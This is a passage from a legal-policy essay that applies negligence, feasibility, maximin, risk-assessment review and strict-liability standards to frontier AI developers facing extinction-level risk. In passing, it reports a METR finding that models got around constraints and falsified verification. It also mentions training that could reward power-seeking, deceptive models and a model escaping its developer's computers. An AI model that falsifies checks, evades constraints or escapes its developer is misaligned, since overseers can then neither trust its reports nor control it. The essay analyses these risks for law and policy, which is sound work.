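| Extra testing | $1 billion | 1 in 1 million | $116 billion | $410 million |
| Delay | $500 billion | 1 in 200,000 | $582 billion | $2.1 billion |

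The review removes ten times as much risk per dollar as the testing, and the testing removes a hundred times as much as the delay. A developer that skips the review is negligent at either value of life. A developer that pays for the review but not the testing is negligent only at the higher value. If it does both but refuses the delay, the case against it is close even at $14.2 million a life. Each precaution a developer takes therefore makes it harder for a plaintiff to argue that it was negligent.

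The ranking of safeguards can change as the developer adopts them. If the testing would find everything the review finds, the review adds nothing once the testing is complete. The ranking also does not determine where to stop, because with a 1% risk and a loss of $116 quadrillion, thousands of safeguards could still be worthwhile.

The method fails when nobody knows how much any safeguard would help, because the safeguards then can't be ranked. The only precaution with a clear effect is withholding the model, which removes all of the risk from that model, at least if no rival replaces it. But judging that precaution requires an estimate of the release's total risk, which is the figure experts disagree about most.

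Suppose again that a thousand releases share the risk from AI equally. If the total risk is 0.12%, as the sceptical forecasters thought, each release carries an expected loss of about $140 billion. If it is 20%, as the worried group thought, each release's expected loss is about $23 trillion. Releasing a model that brings society $1 trillion of benefits would be well worthwhile on the first estimate and plainly negligent on the second.

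A court might still expect the developer to find out which safeguards work. Suppose a $100 million research programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a safeguard that would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a million, and the developer would adopt it at little further cost. On average the programme lowers the risk by 1 in a billion, which is worth $116 million at the official value of life. That is slightly more than the programme costs, so it passes the Hand test, although the 1 in 1,000 is a guess. At $50,000 a life, the programme is worth only $410,000.

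## Would another standard of care do better?

Critics of the Hand test have proposed standards that seem to need neither a probability nor a monetary loss. To compare them, suppose a developer has adopted every safeguard it knows of, its model still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, and releasing it would bring society $1 trillion in benefits. At $14.2 million a life, the expected loss is $11.6 trillion, so the release is negligent under the Hand test.

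### Reducing serious risks as far as feasible

Some tort scholars object that Hand's formula lets a defendant expose strangers to a risk of death whenever the total gains are large enough. Richard Wright argues that negligence law instead protects people's equal right not to be endangered for someone else's benefit. On this view, a developer can't justify a serious risk to the public by its own profits. A socially valuable activity may still leave some danger, but only if the people running it have reduced the danger as far as they feasibly can and what remains is not too serious.

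Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, develops the idea of feasibility in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003). If an activity carries a significant risk of death, Keating would require people to keep adding precautions until the next one threatened the activity's survival. The Hand test lets them stop earlier, when the next precaution costs more than it saves. American law on toxic substances in workplaces already follows a similar rule to Keating's.

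Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. It would prevent only $11.6 million of expected loss, so the Hand test does not require it. The feasibility standard would require it if the original risk was significant and the developer could pay for it and stay in business. This standard avoids putting a price on life, but someone still has to judge whether the probability is high enough to be significant. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, a plurality of the US Supreme Court said that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but that a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might well be. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction falls between these two examples.

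Economists answer that cost has to matter because money can save lives elsewhere. The $1 billion safeguard would save 0.82 lives on average. At the official value of a life, regulators would expect $1 billion to save about 70 lives. This objection is strong if the money would otherwise have protected other people, but weaker if it would have gone to shareholders.

The feasibility standard can also be more lenient than the Hand test, because it does not require ending the activity. The developer in the example has already done everything feasible, so Keating's rule would seem to allow the release. Wright's condition that the remaining risk must not be too serious could still forbid it, and so could defining the activity broadly. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public and stayed in business, so withholding one model is feasible if the activity is developing AI, but not if it is selling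 that model.

Benjamin Zipursky also rejects the formula, but he defines reasonable care as what an ordinarily prudent person with proper concern for others would do, rather than by feasibility. His standard is close to the instruction California jurors receive, and it involves no arithmetic. It is weak here because jurors have no ordinary experience of products that might kill everyone, so they would have to guess at the danger without saying so.

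A few authorities would not accept any chance of death. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, cites a 1946 appeals court decision about coal mining that could have made the ground sink beneath a railway. The court wrote that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The trial lawyer Lehmann, cited in Arvidsson (2023), *Safeguarding the Far Future*, proposed banning any experiment that puts the Earth at risk "to any extent". Under such a rule, no developer could release a frontier model without proving that the risk was zero. Courts do not generally go that far. In 1997 a federal court in Hawaii considered the estimated probabilities and costs and refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium.

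Ramakrishnan believes that fairness between the parties is central to tort law, but thinks it may matter much less when the danger is something like a biological catastrophe. At that scale, preventing harm and providing benefits could outweigh what the plaintiff and defendant owe each other. He adds that people disagree about whether fairness favours negligence or strict liability, and that a rule that is fair to both parties can still hurt outsiders, for example by keeping defensive software from them. His argument is a good reason to count benefits to other people, but it does not show that a developer may ignore those who never agreed to the risk, who would include almost everyone in the case of extinction.

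### Planning for the worst case

Cass Sunstein has long criticised strong forms of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Delay is dangerous too, so a rule against all risk would forbid every option. But Sunstein defends a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms. In *Maximin* (2020), he concludes that choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome is usually a poor rule for regulators because it gives up too much for too little safety.

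He finds it attractive in a few situations: when the worst outcome is so likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also recommend avoiding it, when the probabilities have a fat tail, and when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, the rule is hard to defend if avoiding the worst outcome would be extremely expensive or would sacrifice enormous gains.

There is a real alternative to the Hand test only when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose nobody knew the 1 in 10,000 figure in the example. The worst result of releasing the model is extinction, and the worst result of withholding it is losing $1 trillion of benefits. Under the rule, a court would compare these two results and favour withholding the model. It would need to know only that extinction is worse than losing $1 trillion.

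Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, Sunstein's condition for attending to the worst case is met. A developer's lawyer who used their essay to keep p(doom) out of court could therefore help a plaintiff who was relying on Sunstein.

The lawyer's best reply is that withholding AI might also end in catastrophe, for example if an advanced model could have stopped a pandemic. When both options have the same worst outcome, the rule cannot choose between them. Similarly, Sunstein points out that regulation could prevent "miracles", his term for unlikely but extraordinarily large benefits.

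The rule would also recommend another year's delay every year. If advanced AI would halve the number of annual deaths, a year's delay would result in about 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented, far fewer than the 8.2 billion from extinction. After about 273 years, the deaths from delay would equal those from extinction. Sunstein's limit on the cost of precautions would end the delay sooner, but deciding when requires some idea of how likely extinction is.

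Even an almost absolute rule can depend on probabilities. Arvidsson discusses a draft regulation by Manfred Kohler that would allow technology carrying an existential risk only if the technology remedied a more likely existential risk. To apply this rule to AI, a regulator would have to estimate the probability of both risks.

Sunstein's principle is most useful for irreversible decisions, where he thinks people should pay extra to keep their options open. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and Ramakrishnan explains that people may discover only afterwards how to get the most dangerous behaviour out of the model. Offering the model through the developer's own servers first is a specific precaution, and the argument for it doesn't depend on any particular p(doom).

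The principle fits regulation better than a negligence suit. Johnson notes that in the benzene case the Supreme Court allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions about cancer and to err towards protecting workers too much rather than too little. A private plaintiff has no such freedom, because uncertainty about what a precaution would achieve usually favours the defendant.

### Judging the risk assessment instead of the risk

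To address these uncertainties, Johnson proposes that judges examine how experts reached their conclusions, which he calls a meta-analysis. He points out that the safety argument may contain a mistake, and that calculating the danger may require knowledge that only the experiment can provide. CERN's 2003 safety report relied on black holes evaporating through Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed and which the collider itself might have detected. AI developers have a similar problem if they can learn how a model behaves in the real world only by using it there.

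Arvidsson adopts Johnson's four areas of inquiry. For each, the table gives an example from the collider dispute and a question a judge could ask about an AI developer's risk report.

| Area | The collider | A developer's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Defective theory | Physicists ruled out black holes in 1999, but by 2001 two teams had shown that the collider might make them | How new and how disputed is the theory of what makes models dangerous? |
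| Faulty work | A magnet exploded in 2007 because of a simple design error that four reviews had missed | Have outsiders repeated the tests? |
| Credulity and neglect | A physicist who worked on the safety case later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" | Could worried employees delay the release? |
| Bias and influence | All five members of the safety group came from CERN's own theory division | Do the authors gain if the release goes ahead? |

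A judge could apply these questions to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which Ramakrishnan quotes. In it, Anthropic accepts that some complex training could directly reward a model for seeking power, but says it does not use the very long or real-world tasks that could plausibly do this. This reassurance depends on a new theory about which training is dangerous and on a practice the company could change. Researchers also dispute what existing experiments on deceptive models prove. A judge should therefore give the argument less weight than a well-established one, and should want a new assessment whenever the training changes.

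To look for faulty work, the judge could ask whether AI systems did some of the checking. Developers already use models to test and monitor other models. In a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, companies described models getting around constraints and falsifying verification. If a model that behaves this way helped to produce the safety evidence, someone else should repeat the work.

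Evidence of neglect is more likely to come from internal documents than from the report. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and overruled staff who wanted more time to test it. If a court found this true, the published safety scorecard would be less persuasive even if every number in it were accurate. The report may also be biased, because Anthropic wrote it about its own models, much as CERN assessed its own collider.

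As a further check, Johnson suggests comparing what experts say about their own project with what they say elsewhere. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, thought the danger from the collider was negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis she warned that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest. AI researchers are often more consistent, since some who call current models low-risk also warn publicly about later ones. But a developer whose senior staff held that view would have trouble defending a report that dismissed catastrophe as impossible.

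If these questions raised serious doubts, Johnson would have a court grant a preliminary injunction. Arvidsson would extend the approach beyond injunctions and courts, perhaps to an international agency. The reviewer would ask whether the assessment is currently as reliable as it ought to be. If not, the project would have to wait, but it would not be permanently banned. In the meantime, outsiders could repeat the calculations, or a "blue" team could try to assess the risk objectively while a "red" team tried to demonstrate a danger.

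The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström has pointed out that, by such reasoning, even sharpening a pencil with a kitchen knife might be unsafe, because physics as we know it might be badly wrong. Arvidsson replies that nobody has described a credible way for a pencil to destroy the world, whereas published papers at least treated dangerous black holes as theoretically possible. His distinction is much like the German court's demand for a coherent account of the danger, which the main AI scenarios would probably satisfy.

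A more serious problem is that almost every frontier model would fail. The relevant theories are new, the safety arguments are long, and the leading experts often work for the developers. Arvidsson suggests that ten years of open scrutiny is more likely to expose a flaw than one year. But Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, so development could not continue at anything like its present pace if developers had to wait even a year.

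The approach also measures the quality of an assessment rather than the danger of the model. In the example, independent experts might carefully confirm the 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction. Their report would pass all four inquiries, although the release would fail the Hand test by more than ten to one. The approach still requires some judgment about probability and loss, because a reviewer has to decide how much reliability is enough, and Arvidsson accepts that this depends on what is at stake.

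### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law applies strict liability to these activities because they are uncommon and remain very dangerous even with care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes the same argument, and the law professor Renee Henson has defended strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI models.

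Under strict liability, a court would still decide what caused the harm and how much the victims lost, but the developer rather than the court would weigh the cost of each safeguard against the damages it might avoid, and would do so before releasing the model. If the developer could pay for any harm, it would have a reason to take the precautions the Hand test recommends, and a judge would not need to estimate the probability of an accident that had already happened. The developer would also have to consider whether releasing the model was worth the remaining risk, a question Weil doubts courts will ask in a negligence case.

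This works much less well for the largest losses. In Ramakrishnan's example of three safety regimes and a $200 billion disaster, suppose again that the developer has only $5 billion. The table shows its expected costs under strict liability.

| Safeguards | Cost of safeguards | Expected payment to victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
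| Advanced | $50 million | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced regime if courts accepted that as reasonable care. If courts insisted on the comprehensive regime, it would choose the basic one under either rule. Strict liability alone would not stop the developer from releasing the model with the 1 in 10,000 risk, because the developer would expect to pay nothing for extinction.

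Insurance could make up for a developer's limited assets, but only for some harms. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) argues that whether a company should pay for the remaining risk depends on the kind of risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not make AI financial advisers pay for market losses, which hit many people at once and are uninsurable. An insurer could probably cover the losses from a hospital shutdown, but not those from extinction.

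The main legal objection is that releasing software may not qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil himself accepts that treating it as one would significantly extend the law. Ramakrishnan points out that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The Restatement's commentary on guns, for example, attributes the danger to their improper use, not their sale. The Restatement also excludes activities in common usage, and developing powerful models may become common. The argument about sellers is much weaker if a model causes harm without anyone misusing it, especially if it escapes from the developer's own computers, which is closer to a tiger escaping from its owner.

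Strict liability for every harm would also be too broad. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft, and a developer that had to pay might make the model worse at teaching all its other students. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) likewise calls proposals for across-the-board strict liability a "siren song".

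Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities avoids that result but requires a court to decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably would. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated software would, or one that finds flaws only in simple programs. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to separate them is by how likely each is to cause serious harm, which is a judgment courts already make in negligence cases. A court would therefore still have to assess the risk, though perhaps once for a whole class of models instead of in every case. A legislature could define the class by statute, which would remove the doctrinal objections, but it would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to include.
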